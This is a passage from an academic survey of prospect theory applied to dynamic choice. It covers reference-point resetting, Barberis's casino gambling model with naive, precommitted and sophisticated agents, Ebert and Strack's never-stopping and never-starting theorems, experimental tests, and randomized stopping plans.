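In his first experiment, participants could stake part of an endowment in each of four rounds. They won seven times the stake if a die showed their lucky number, and otherwise lost it. After round three, one group settled up, with losers handing back their lost money from an envelope. The other group saw its balance but exchanged no money. Among participants who had lost all three rounds, the change in stake from round three to round four was 38 cents higher in the group that exchanged no money, a statistically significant difference.

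Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 participants, who each received €8 and could stake up to €2 per round. Among those who had lost three times, the average stake rose by 4 cents in the paper group and fell by 12 cents in the realized group. This 16-cent difference was 42% of the original effect and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Among participants with at least one win in the first three rounds, the paper group's change was 22 cents higher than the realized group's, which was significant. The effect was also significant across all participants, but there was no effect in two further experiments with symmetric and negatively skewed bets.

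The results moderately support the idea that the reference point resets when a gain or loss is realized. A reset can make people more cautious after a gain as well as after a loss, as it does in the favourable bet above. Evidence that paper losses increase risk-taking is weaker, since the 4-cent rise in the replication could easily be due to chance. However, Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, found that slot-machine players in a real casino took more risk after both paper losses and paper gains within a visit.

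Realizing a gain or loss may also reset the reference point only partly. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* examines forced sales of investment funds. On average, investors reinvested 83% of the money after a gain but only 40% after a loss. If realization had moved every reference point fully to current wealth, the earlier gain or loss would not affect later choices through the value function. The gap could have other causes, however, such as investors drawing conclusions about funds from their own experience.

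A reset of the reference point also does not show by itself that anyone changed a plan. Participants in the die experiment chose one stake at a time, so those who became cautious after settling up may have expected that they would.

### What a reinforcement learner must keep track of

In a Markov decision process, an agent with linear weighting can handle a foreseen, rule-governed reference point by carrying it in the augmented state. With s again the reward so far, R the reference point, g the updating rule and r the reward from action a, the recursion becomes

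Vₙ(x, s, R) = maxₐ Σ q(x′ | x, a) Vₙ₊₁(x′, s + r, g(R, s + r)).

At the end the agent receives v(s − R), where R is the reference point just before the last reward. The agent can plan backwards from the end as usual, and its later choices agree with its plan.

If the reference point resets fully at every step, this final comparison covers only the last reward. The agent can instead add up v(r) over all steps. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process with v(r) in place of r, and the agent no longer needs s or R. However, the objective is now the sum of the values of separate rewards rather than the value of the total return.

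That remedy does not work when the agent fails to foresee the reset, because recording today's R does not correct its forecast of tomorrow's. At each date the agent solves the problem as if R will stay fixed, then at the next date it solves another with a new R. No single value function describes both the agent's plan and its later choices. An observer who knows g can still predict those choices by solving each date's problem in turn and keeping only the first action from each solution.

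When expectations serve as the reference point, the state must include the beliefs the agent held entering the period, which are whole probability distributions. The agent must also find plans consistent with those beliefs, so ordinary maximization over the enlarged state is not enough. Under any of these rules, a curved weighting function reintroduces the dependence on outcomes that did not occur, and including R in the state does not remove it.

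## Three kinds of gambler in a five-round casino

The examples so far have had one or two chance moves. With five, an agent can change its distribution of winnings and losses by choosing when to leave, and it has more opportunities to abandon its plan. Barberis built such a model to explain why people visit casinos. Standard economics does not easily explain this, because a person with concave utility over wealth refuses every bet that loses money on average. Cumulative prospect theory also seemed unlikely to explain it. The theory easily explains why people buy lottery tickets, but many casino games have far less skewed payoffs, and loss aversion makes an even-money bet still less attractive.

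In the model, a casino offers an agent up to five bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing $10. The agent can decline to enter. If it enters, it sees the result of each bet before deciding whether to take the next, and it can leave after any bet. It chooses by the CPT value of its total winnings on leaving, and its reference point stays at its wealth on entry. Barberis defends evaluating winnings over the whole visit by noting that people ask a friend back from a casino how much they won there, rather than how much they won in each game or over the past year. Blackjack comes closest to the model, since a player who knows the basic strategy wins a round with a probability close to one half.

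### Making a lottery out of coin tosses

Barberis's main example has a value function with exponent 0.95, a weighting parameter of 0.5 and a loss aversion of 1.5. Compared with the median estimates, this agent distorts probabilities more and is less averse to losses. It would still refuse a single bet, which it values at −1.6, and it would refuse to play all five bets without the right to leave, but with that right it is willing to enter. Its best plan is to leave if it loses the first bet, or if its winnings later fall back to zero, and otherwise to stay to the end.

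The table gives the probability of each final total in multiples of 1/32. The last column shows the results for the same agent if it is naive and replans after every bet.

| Final total | All five bets | Best plan at entry | Naive agent's actual play |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +$30 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| +$10 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| $0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| −$10 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| −$30 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
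| −$50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average number of bets | 5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| CPT value at entry | −4.6 | 3.0 | −6.3 |

The average total is zero in all three columns because no rule for leaving can change the average of a series of fair bets, but the rule can change the shape of the distribution. Leaving after a loss limits the total loss to $10, while staying after wins keeps the chance of winning $50. The resulting distribution is positively skewed, like that of a lottery ticket, with a frequent small loss and a rare large gain.

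Probability weighting makes this shape attractive. The 1/32 chance of $50 gets a weight of 0.131, more than four times its probability, while the 1/2 chance of losing $10 gets a weight of only 0.354. The gains add 7.7 to the plan's value and the losses subtract 4.7, so the agent values the plan as much as a sure gain of about $3.20.

### After four wins and after four losses

Suppose the agent has won four times and is $40 ahead. A last bet would leave it $50 or $30 ahead. It finishes with at least $30 whatever it does, so only the value above that level matters. Stopping adds v(40) − v(30), or 8.0, for certain, while betting adds v(50) − v(30), or 15.8, if it wins.

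| When the agent compares | Stop after four wins | Bet again |
|---|---|---|
| At entry | w(1/16) × 8.0 = 1.3 | w(1/32) × 15.8 = 2.1 |
| After four wins | 8.0 | w(1/2) × 15.8 = 5.6 |

At entry, the probability of five wins in a row is 1/32, which the agent overweights, so it plans to bet. After four wins, the probability of a fifth is 1/2, which it underweights, so it stops and takes the $40. It would stop there for any exponent and weighting parameter strictly between 0 and 1, because w(1/2) is then below one half and the step from $30 to $40 is worth more than the step from $40 to $50.

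After four losses, the values are the same numbers with the opposite sign, multiplied by 1.5 for loss aversion. When the agent enters the casino, it values stopping at that point at −2.0 and making the last bet at −3.1, so it prefers to stop. Once it has actually lost four times, it values stopping at −11.9 and betting at −8.4, so it bets.

An agent following its best plan never loses four times in a row, because it leaves after one loss. But after that loss it already wants to break the plan, as the agent in the earlier two-toss example did. Leaving at −$10 now has a value of −13.4, while one more toss has a value of −9.1.

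### What the three agents do

The naive agent enters with the best plan and then does roughly the opposite. It continues after one win and narrowly prefers to continue after two. If it is ahead after three rounds, it leaves with its $10 or $30. If it is behind, it keeps betting until it is even or the casino makes it leave. It therefore gives up the chance of $50 that attracted it and accepts a 6/32 chance of losing $30 or more, which could not happen under its plan. At entry, it would have considered this distribution as bad as a sure loss of about $4.55.

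Barberis classifies such behaviour by whether the agent spends less time in the casino, on average, when it leaves with a loss (a loss-exit plan) or with a gain (a gain-exit plan). The naive agent in the example plans to leave after one round with a loss and after five with a gain, but it actually leaves after three rounds with a gain and after five with a loss.

The precommitted agent makes the same plan and carries it out, so it obtains the distribution worth 3.0. Barberis assumes that it gives no weight to what its later selves will want. He notes that one can defend this by treating the later wish to deviate as an error, since that wish ignores risks the agent took earlier that did not materialize.

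A sophisticated agent with no means of commitment works backwards from the last bet. It knows that it would chase losses near the end of the evening. In the example, it would therefore leave after a single loss, because leaving has a value of −13.4 and staying has a value of −14.7. It would also leave after a single win. The five-round casino then has the same value to it as one coin toss, −1.6, so it stays out. Barberis suggests that such reasoning may partly explain why most Americans do not gamble in casinos.

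In a note, Barberis distinguishes two forms of naivety. A gambler may not know that the temptation will come, or may expect it but wrongly believe that they can resist. Barberis thinks that gamblers may learn to avoid the first mistake after many casino visits, but that they may take much longer to unlearn the second, since people often keep trusting their self-control after it has repeatedly failed.

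### The search over 8,000 sets of parameters

To see how much these results depend on the example, Barberis took 20 evenly spaced values each of the exponent (from 0 to 1), the weighting parameter (from 0.3 to 1) and loss aversion (from 1 to 4). For each of the 8,000 combinations, he computed the value of the possible plans for the five-round casino.

| Agent | Combinations for which it enters | Plan at entry | Behaviour inside |
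|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,813 | Loss-exit in 1,021, gain-exit in 792 | Gain-exit in all 1,813 |
| Precommitted | 1,813 | The same | As planned |
| Sophisticated | 753 | Gain-exit | As planned |

The naive and precommitted agents enter in the same cases because they solve the same problem when deciding whether to enter. The sophisticated agent enters only in cases where they do, since any strategy it expects to follow is also available to an agent that can commit. In the remaining 1,060 cases, an agent enters only if it can commit to its plan or believes that it will follow it.

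Loss-exit plans attract agents with strong probability weighting, weak loss aversion and an exponent close to 1. Strong weighting magnifies the small chance of a large gain, and an exponent close to 1 reduces the value of that gain only slightly. Gain-exit plans produce the opposite distribution, with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. They attract agents with a low exponent, for whom a large loss is only slightly worse than a small one, or agents that barely distort probabilities. An agent with an exponent of 0.5, linear weighting and a loss aversion of 1.2 enters with such a plan. Because its reference point is fixed, it has no reason to abandon the plan later.

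In the 1,021 loss-exit cases, 56% of the total, the naive agent ends up doing roughly the reverse of what it planned. In the other 792, the gain-exit cases, its plan and its behaviour are similar. The agent therefore shows gain-exit behaviour in all 1,813 cases. These counts describe an evenly spaced grid and do not estimate how many people gamble. The loss-exit cases lie closer to Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates than the gain-exit cases, most of which lie far from them.

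For a casino with two rounds, Barberis replaces the search with an exact solution. The loss-exit plan then gives a 1/4 chance of winning $20 and a 1/2 chance of losing $10. Its value is positive if

K = 2^α × w(1/4) / w(1/2)

is greater than λ. In that case the naive agent enters, intending to stop after a loss and continue after a win, and then does exactly the reverse. If K is below 1/λ, all three agents enter with a gain-exit plan and keep to it. Between these values, nobody enters.

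The agent in the main example has K = 1.46, slightly below its λ of 1.5, so it narrowly refuses two rounds, although it accepts five. One cost of naivety also doesn't appear with two rounds, because the agent plays the second round half the time under either plan and so stays as long on average as it intended. In the five-round casino, it usually stays longer than planned. When the odds are unfavourable, this increases its average losses, so casinos can profit from the difference between its plan and its behaviour.

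### More rounds, or no closing time

At the median estimates (exponent 0.88, weighting parameter 0.65, loss aversion 2.25), nobody enters the five-round casino. Extra rounds never make entering less attractive to a naive or precommitted agent, because it can always plan not to play them. To find out how many rounds are enough for these agents to enter, Barberis directly valued one plan, the one from the main example: leave after a first loss or on returning to zero, and otherwise play all T rounds.

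Under this plan, the probability of finishing at least T + 2 − 2j bets ahead is the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1, divided by 2^T. For five rounds, the probabilities of finishing at least $50, $30 and $10 ahead are 1/32, 4/32 and 6/32, as in the table above. The only possible loss is $10, with probability 1/2. At the median estimates, the plan's value first becomes positive at T = 26.

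This shows that 26 rounds are enough, but fewer might be too. In *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) computed the best plan for the same parameters, allowing the gambler to toss coins as well, and found that its value is positive with 25 or more rounds. They also found that Barberis's condition holds with 20 or more rounds when the weighting parameters are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

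The 26-round result depends heavily on the weights of rare events. The agent has only a 4.9% chance of finishing $60 or more ahead, but those outcomes account for about nine tenths of the value of its gains. Tversky and Kahneman did not consider their formula reliable at probabilities this low.

Barberis also removes the closing time. With fair bets the problem then has no sensible answer, because an agent that never has to leave is certain to reach any target eventually, however high, and can make its plan as valuable as it likes. A limit on losses does not always cure this. The problem remains if the exponent is larger than the weighting parameter, as it is at the median estimates. Barberis therefore gives each bet a winning probability p below one half and sets a loss limit of $1,000. He considers plans with one upper and one lower exit point. An agent that leaves a bets ahead or b bets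 behind reaches the upper point first with probability

(ρᵇ − 1) / (ρᵃ⁺ᵇ − 1), where ρ = (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.45 and the preferences of the main example, the best plan is to leave at +$70 or −$10. The agent has about a 5.6% chance of reaching +$70, so the plan loses $5.53 on average, but its CPT value is slightly positive. If the naive agent loses the first $10, it plays on. While it is behind, it again leaves only when it has to, at the $1,000 loss limit, which is 100 times the loss it planned to accept.

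The naive agent enters this casino for 1,007 combinations on the same grid, and in 309 of them it enters with a loss-exit plan. Barberis has to define a loss-exit plan differently here, as one under which the agent is more likely to leave with a loss than with a gain. In *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, Hu and Zhou (2026) study a precommitted agent who faces unfair odds and no closing time. At the median estimates, with separate weighting for gains and losses, this agent refuses to enter if p is below 0.3563.

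### Leaving the bank card at home

A precommitted agent needs a way to bind itself. Barberis's example is a gambler who takes a small amount of cash to the casino and leaves the bank card at home. After losing the cash, the gambler may badly want to keep gambling but has to go home. Barberis writes that anecdotal reports suggest this strategy is common, though he offers no data.

Limiting cash enforces only part of the loss-exit plan. Someone who brings $10, wins once and then loses once still has $10 and can bet again, although the plan was to leave on returning to zero. The limit also does not make a winner keep betting. In the main example, however, it removes most of the harm from replanning by preventing the larger losses. If the agent brings only $10 and replans after every bet, its actual play has a value at entry of about 0.9, compared with 3.0 for the full plan and −6.3 for replanning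 with no cash limit.

This fits Barberis's observation that the conflict is more severe after losses. His agent planned to stop at every point where it was behind, but later wants to bet at all of them. When it is ahead, its plan and its later preference differ at only a few points. Barberis knows of no common device that keeps winning gamblers playing, but casinos have a reason to help, since they earn more the longer people stay. He suggests this may be why some offer free meals and rooms to people who are winning. The practice is weak evidence for his explanation, however, because casinos would have the same motive to keep any winning customer.

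### How far the results reach

Except in the two-round case, Barberis compared the agents by enumerating their plans. The five-round casino has 15 points at which an agent can stay or leave, and so up to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, plans, many of them equivalent. He reports similar results for ten rounds, but the computation needed grows very quickly with the number of rounds. An exhaustive search by Hu and colleagues for a single set of parameters took 39 seconds for five rounds and 27 hours for seven, and they estimated that eight would take 300 days.

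They do prove that a naive agent never chooses to leave while it is behind, whatever the horizon. With one bet left, the standard weighting and value functions make an agent that is behind prefer to bet. With more rounds left, it can still choose to make just one bet, so it still prefers betting to leaving.

Barberis's agents also choose only among plans that depend on the round and the current total, not on the order of past wins and losses or on a coin toss. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* shows that both additions can raise the value of the best plan. Hu and colleagues find an improvement of less than 0.01% in the main example, but a much larger one for some other parameters.

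The fixed reference point matters more. If it moved to current wealth after every bet and the naive agent did not foresee this, the agent would face each bet as if it had just arrived at a casino offering only the remaining rounds. With the preferences of the main example, the agent would enter a casino with five, four or three rounds but not one with two, so it would play exactly three rounds and leave, whether it was winning or losing.

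## Naive agents that never stop and sophisticated agents that never start

Barberis's naive gambler leaves the five-round casino if it is ahead in the later rounds, because the few remaining even-money bets of fixed size can no longer produce a lottery-like distribution. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack (2015) proved that if such a distribution is always available, a naive agent never stops gambling, however unfavourable the odds. Their companion paper showed that a sophisticated agent that cannot commit to a plan will not start, no matter how favourable the odds are.

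### A small bet that is always attractive

Take a bet that wins 19 with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses 1. It is fair and, like a lottery ticket, right-skewed. Suppose that v is straight on each side of the reference point and that losses count 2.25 times. For an agent at its reference point, the 1992 weighting estimates give the bet a value of

19 × w⁺(0.05) − 2.25 × w⁻(0.95) = 2.50 − 1.91 = 0.59.

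The agent gives the win a weight of more than two and a half times its probability, enough to overcome its loss aversion. It refuses an even chance of winning or losing 1, which it values at −0.60. It strongly dislikes the reverse of the first bet, a 5% chance of losing 19 and a 95% chance of winning 1, which it values at −3.97.

Loss aversion is an obstacle only near the reference point. If the agent is far enough ahead or behind, both outcomes lie on the same side of the kink and the bet becomes more attractive:

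| Position | Value of the bet minus value of stopping |
|---|---|
| At the reference point | 0.59 |
| Ahead by at least 1 | 1.63 |
| Behind by at least 19 | 4.50 |

At positions in between, the agent can shrink the bet until neither outcome crosses the reference point, so some version of the bet is attractive at every wealth level.

Ebert and Strack call this skewness preference in the small and prove it under two assumptions. The first is that the value function has a finite slope on each side of every wealth level, and that the ratio of the slope just below to the slope just above never exceeds some finite number λ. For a typical value function this number is the loss aversion. The second assumption is that probability weighting outweighs loss aversion, meaning that some probability p satisfies both

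w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp).

By the theorem, the agent then prefers some arbitrarily small, fair, two-outcome bet to keeping its wealth, whatever its wealth level. The proof shrinks the bet until v is almost linear on each side of current wealth, so the comparison depends only on the kink and the decision weights.

At p = 0.05, the first condition requires a weight above 0.106, and the estimated weight is 0.132. The second requires a weight below 0.894, and the estimate is 0.850. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and a loss aversion of 2.25, Ebert and Strack find that the winning probability can reach 7.2%. This figure matches the averaged weighting parameter of 0.65, while the separate estimates for gains and losses allow about 8.4%. The bets therefore need not be extremely skewed. They need not be fair either, since the agent in the example,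 at its reference point, still accepts if the prize falls to 14.6, when the bet loses an average of about 22 cents per dollar at risk.

Tversky and Kahneman's power function does not satisfy the first assumption, because it is infinitely steep at the reference point. Shrinking a bet there cannot make an unattractive bet attractive, since it reduces the value of the gain and of the loss in the same proportion. With the exponent of 0.88, the agent values the 19-to-1 bet at −0.16 and needs more skewness, such as a 1% chance of winning 99, which it values at 1.03. It accepts a fair bet only if the winning probability is below about 3.8%, which is slightly below the range in which Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formula. Ebert and Strack treat this case separately and obtain similar results, including attractive bets of any size. The condition is much easier to meet away from the reference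 point. An agent that is ahead accepts a fair bet with any winning probability below about 0.34, provided the bet is small enough.

### From one bet to never stopping

The dynamic theorem concerns a diffusion, a random process that moves continuously, such as Brownian motion. The process may represent a gambler's wealth or an asset's price. The naive agent watches it and can stop at any moment, but does so only if no strategy has a higher CPT value than stopping immediately.

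To create the bet, the agent needs only two thresholds. It plans to stop if wealth falls from x to a or rises from x to b, whichever happens first. For a process without drift, the probability of reaching b first is

p = (x − a) / (b − a).

If a is one unit below current wealth and b is 19 units above it, then p is 1/20 and the plan produces the bet in the example. By the static theorem, at any wealth level an agent prefers some plan with thresholds like these to stopping.

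Suppose that wealth then falls to a. The agent planned to stop there, but a is now its current wealth, and it again prefers continuing until wealth reaches one of two new thresholds around a. The same happens at b, so the naive agent postpones its exit at every threshold it reaches and never stops. A technical condition excludes plans such as waiting for a high target with no limit on losses, so the result does not rely on the unbounded plans possible in Barberis's casino without a closing time.

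Negative drift does not change the conclusion, because over a very short distance random movement dominates the drift. Consider a process that loses 1 per day on average, with a standard deviation of 1 per day, and keep the ratio of the two distances at 19 to 1:

| Stop after a fall of | Or after a rise of | Probability of the rise first | Value of the plan, per unit of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
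| 1 | 19 | Practically zero | −2.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.004 | −1.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.041 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.56 |

The larger plans are very unfavorable, but the smaller ones are nearly fair, and the agent continues if even one plan is attractive. For the general proof, Ebert and Strack relabel the wealth levels so that the process has no drift on the new scale. This stretches v smoothly and leaves the ratio of slopes at any kink unchanged, so the static theorem still applies.

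The reference point can take any value and can change over time, as long as the agent treats it as fixed when making each decision. The theorem does not cover reference points that depend on the agent's own plans, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model.

A strong taste for risk alone would not make an agent gamble forever. An expected-utility maximizer with utility exp(αx) loves risk at every wealth level, but still stops a Brownian motion with negative drift μ if the variance σ² is below 2|μ|/α. Ebert and Strack prove a similar result for any utility function that grows no faster than exponentially around the current wealth level. The naive CPT agent, by contrast, never stops any diffusion that the theorem covers.

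### Ruin, unused options and unsold shares

Ebert and Strack apply the theorem to three standard problems. The first is a casino with no closing time, where the gambler's wealth follows a Brownian motion with negative drift and the gambler must leave when it reaches zero. The naive agent never leaves voluntarily, so it goes bankrupt with probability 1, even though each of its plans to keep gambling may involve a loss of only a few cents.

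In the second problem, the agent holds an option that pays X − K if the agent exercises it at price X, and nothing if the agent never does. The option can represent an opportunity to invest in a project that costs K. The price has negative drift. If X is already above K, the agent could take a sure profit at once, but it always prefers to wait a little longer and ends up with nothing.

The third case is the sale of a share. Barberis had suggested that his casino model could also describe an investor, and that the naive agent would sell winning shares and keep losing ones. This explanation of the disposition effect fails in continuous time, because the naive agent keeps both. Ebert and Strack point out that Vicky Henderson's 2012 model, which has loss aversion and an S-shaped value function but no probability weighting, does predict reasonable selling behaviour. Probability weighting, which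 explains why people buy lottery tickets, also prevents the naive agent from ever selling.

### Why the sophisticated agent stays out

Ebert and Strack's companion paper, *Never, Ever Getting Started*, is about the sophisticated agent. For the specifications that fit the empirical evidence, this agent never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gain. Ebert dates the working paper to 2016, and it has since appeared in *Mathematical Finance*.

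Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2017) summarize the argument in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*. It covers strategies that depend only on current wealth and do not randomize, which are essentially pairs of thresholds. Any such strategy must still appeal to the agent when wealth is just below the upper threshold. At that point it offers a very likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, the kind of risk a CPT agent dislikes most.

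A plan to continue until wealth reaches 0 or 20 illustrates this. Suppose v is linear and all these amounts count as gains. In the last column, an added upward drift gives an agent at 10 an 88% chance of reaching 20 before 0.

| Current wealth, and value of stopping | Value of continuing, no drift | Value of continuing, upward drift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 16.7 |
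| 19 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| 19.9 | 18.8 | 19.7 |

Without drift, the plan appeals to an agent at 5 but not at 10, so a sophisticated agent at 5 cannot count on reaching 20. It could instead aim for the highest point at which it would still continue, just under 7. But it would abandon a plan to stop at 0 or 7 at any point above 2.3. Each lower target fails in the same way, until no target remains.

With the upward drift, an agent at 5, 10 or 15 prefers to continue, in some cases strongly, but at 19 it prefers to stop. More drift moves the point of defection closer to 20 without removing it, because the ratio of the bad outcome's decision weight to its probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The agent therefore does not start, even when the expected gain is very high.

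The argument therefore needs stronger probability weighting than the never-stopping theorem does. For the naive agent, it is enough if w⁺ has a slope above λ near 0 and w⁻ has a slope above λ near 1, so a slope slightly above 2.25 will do. The sophisticated agent refuses every gain, however high, only if the slope has no upper bound. Write k for twice the drift times the distance between the thresholds, divided by the variance per unit of time. If v is straight, an agent just below the upper threshold continues whenever the slope of w⁺ at 1 is less than

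(eᵏ − 1) / k.

In the example with drift, k is 4 and this limit is 13.4. A weighting function with a slope of 10 at probability 1 would let the agent complete the plan, and no experiment has measured the slope there. The prediction that the agent refuses every favourable investment therefore depends on the shape of the formula near probability 1, where its inventors did not trust it. The prediction that the agent refuses fair bets has better support, because the agent without drift already defects at 10, where the relevant probability is one half.

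Strack and Ebert report that the sophisticated agent takes fewer risks than an expected-utility maximizer with the same utility function and no probability weighting. Although the weighting makes a single lottery ticket attractive, it makes the agent more cautious when carrying out a strategy over time, because the agent's wariness of its future selves can outweigh the appeal of rare gains.

### One round of reasoning

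Huang and colleagues connect the two extremes by modelling how a naive agent could become sophisticated. The agent starts from some stopping rule, assumes that all its later selves will follow it, and asks whether to stop or continue now. The answers at all wealth levels form a new rule, and the agent repeats this until the rule no longer changes. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this procedure always ends in an equilibrium for one-dimensional processes.

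The price of some assets tends to zero in the long run. This can happen even when the expected return is positive, because a price that multiplies up and down at random can rise on average while almost every individual path declines. If the naive rule for such an asset is never to stop, a sophisticated agent expects its later selves never to sell and so expects to end up with nothing. It therefore sells at once at any positive price. Repeating this reasoning leaves the rule unchanged, so one round is enough.

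In this setting, stopping immediately is an equilibrium whatever the agent's preferences. If all later selves will stop at once, continuing for an instant makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to deviate. The never-starting result therefore adds only that no other pair of thresholds is an equilibrium.

Huang and colleagues also look for cases in which neither extreme occurs. One is a payoff that reaches a maximum at a finite price, for example because it is capped. A naive agent stops at the cap because it has nothing more to gain. They state that a sophisticated agent would also wait for the cap, but this conflicts with their test for an equilibrium. If the payoff in the table above is capped at 20 and the price has no drift, an agent at 19 can take 19 now or wait, which it values at 15.9, so it does not wait.

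In a second case, both types of agent wait for the same finite price. The agent holds an option with exercise price K on an asset whose drift is −σ²/2. Its weighting function is w(p) = (p² + p)/2, which gives every chance of a gain a weight below its probability. The naive and sophisticated agents both exercise the option when the price reaches 1.5K. The problem is still time-inconsistent, since an agent that could commit at a price of 1.2K would choose to wait for about 1.58K, but the inconsistency lowers the target only a little. However, the weighting functions that fit most experiments, unlike this one, overweight small chances of large gains.

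### Coarser bets and a last round

Continuous time makes skewed bets available at every moment, but an agent may never stop even without it. In a game with a last round, this depends on whether the agent can still find an attractive bet in that round. An agent that is ahead in the five-round casino cannot find one. Ebert and Strack keep Barberis's framework and change only the probability of winning a round, from 1/2 to 1/37, as for a bet on a single number in French roulette. They find that an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's estimated preferences then never stops before the casino closes, whatever the number of rounds.

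At the usual payout of 35 to 1, a $1 bet on one number loses 2.7 cents on average, but its value at the median estimates, including the curvature of v, is 0.16. This value is only slightly positive, and it falls to −0.02 with the averaged weighting parameter of 0.65. An agent at its reference point with one spin left would then leave without betting.

Even-money bets can also keep the agent playing if it can vary its stakes and has enough time, as Ebert and Strack show for an infinite horizon. A gambler who stakes $1 on a fair coin and bets the full amount again after each win, for up to five tosses, has a 1/32 chance of winning $31 and otherwise loses $1. At the median estimates, this plan has a value of 0.12. With fixed stakes, the gambler needed about 25 available rounds to have an attractive plan.

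In the same five-toss example, an agent that has won four times is $15 ahead, and the last toss would leave it $31 ahead or $1 behind. Stopping has a value of 10.8 and tossing 7.6, so it would stop. A sophisticated agent foresees this and finds by the same reasoning that it would stop after any earlier win too. The only plan it would carry out is a single even-money toss, which it refuses. But it would buy a lottery ticket that offered the same 1/32 chance in one draw, because it could not stop partway through. Never starting therefore depends on the risk resolving gradually while the agent can still leave. It is a poor prediction for roulette or lottery tickets, and even in Barberis's casino the sophisticated agent enters under some preferences.

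In some settings, the naive agent can take only large, nearly symmetric bets. Ebert and Strack mention blackjack at $10,000 a hand, indivisible investments, and illiquid assets whose prices jump. They accept that Barberis's predictions may be reasonable in such settings, and consider it an empirical question whether small, skewed bets are available.

### Does anyone behave like this?

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey (2024), in *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, tested stopping behaviour in a laboratory under conditions close to those of the theorem. Participants watched Brownian motions with zero or negative drift and a fixed expiry date. They set an upper and a lower bound, and when the process reached either one, they could sell or set new bounds and continue. About 95% started the process with zero drift, and about 60% gambled even at the most negative drift. Most stopped the zero-drift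 process before it expired, and they stopped earlier the more negative the drift was.

Neither extreme fits these choices, because a sophisticated agent would not have started and a naive one would have continued to the end at every drift. The naive agent comes closer in one respect, since 93% of participants changed their initial strategy at least once. However, Heimer and colleagues found that more people accept a risk when they can commit to their plan. A fully naive agent would see no use in commitment, so at least some people seem to have partial foresight.

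The idealized setting explains part of the failure. Suppose an agent's wealth follows a driftless process with a standard deviation of $1 per day, and the agent plans to stop once it has lost 1 cent or gained 19 cents. It reaches one of these thresholds after 2.7 minutes on average, so it would replace its plan more than 500 times a day, each time without effort or delay. An investor who checks the price once a day cannot follow such plans and instead faces one fairly large, roughly symmetric bet each day.

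The assumption of permanent naivety is hard to defend under the same conditions. Someone who has planned to stop at a small loss 500 times since yesterday, and never has, has strong evidence that they don't follow such plans. A fully sophisticated agent, by contrast, must foresee its choice at every wealth level and respond to even a tiny risk of abandoning its plan near the upper threshold. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014), Henderson, Hobson and Tse's reply to the never-stopping theorem, keeps the assumption of naivety and shows that the agent may stop voluntarily if it can randomize.

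More realistic agents would not fully rescue the theory, however. Ebert and Strack conclude that probability weighting and naivety together lead to unrealistic predictions, but they allow that a pure prospect theory model may be a straw man, since it gives strange results for small probabilities even in single choices. The theory's treatment of small stakes is also a problem. Away from the reference point, the naive agent needs only a moderately unlikely gain to keep gambling, well within the range that experiments have covered. But it must also overweight a 5% chance of 19 cents as strongly as a 5% chance of $19. Cumulative prospect theory implies this because an outcome's decision weight depends on its probability and rank, not its size. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued chances of winning sums like $100, which is little evidence about bets of a few cents.

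Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey use salience theory, which lacks this feature and gives extra weight to outcomes that contrast strongly with the alternative. When a bet is very small, all its outcomes are close to current wealth, so the contrasts nearly vanish and the weights approach the true probabilities. A naive agent with these preferences still likes right-skewed bets of moderate size and still changes its plans, but it stops any Brownian motion whose drift is sufficiently negative.

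## Randomized and path-dependent stopping plans

A CPT agent can sometimes do better by randomizing between stopping and continuing a gamble than by choosing either outright. An expected-utility agent never gains from randomizing. If continuing has expected utility C and stopping has expected utility S, then continuing with probability θ has expected utility θC + (1 − θ)S, which cannot exceed the larger of C and S.

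Under CPT, the value of a mixture of two prospects is not the average of their values, because mixing changes the cumulative probabilities before w transforms them. A preference is quasi-convex if no mixture of two prospects is better than both. Hu (2016), in *Casino gambling problem under probability weighting*, attributes the benefit of randomizing to CPT's lack of quasi-convexity, a property that expected utility has.

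### A coin before a single bet

Suppose a casino offers one fair bet to win or lose $1, and the agent takes it with probability q. It then wins with probability q/2 and loses with probability q/2, so at the median estimates the plan has the value

w⁺(q/2) − 2.25 × w⁻(q/2).

The plan's value is −0.60 if the agent always bets. For very small p, w⁺(p) is close to p^0.61 and w⁻(p) is close to p^0.69, so their ratio is about p^(−0.08), which grows without limit as p falls. The ratio exceeds the loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 when p is below about 3.9 in 100,000. The plan therefore has a positive value only if the agent bets on fewer than about one in 13,000 visits.

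Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that a gambler may enter a casino that allows only one bet. The conclusion follows from the formula, but it has little practical content. The best plan takes the bet about once in 60,000 visits, and for a $10 bet it is worth as much as a sure gain of less than three hundredths of a cent. It also depends on weights at probabilities more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.05 at which Tversky and Kahneman stopped trusting their formula. Small changes in loss aversion move the threshold a long way:

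| Loss aversion | Chance of winning below which the plan has a positive value |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 460 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 in 100,000 |
| 2.25 | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 in 100,000 |

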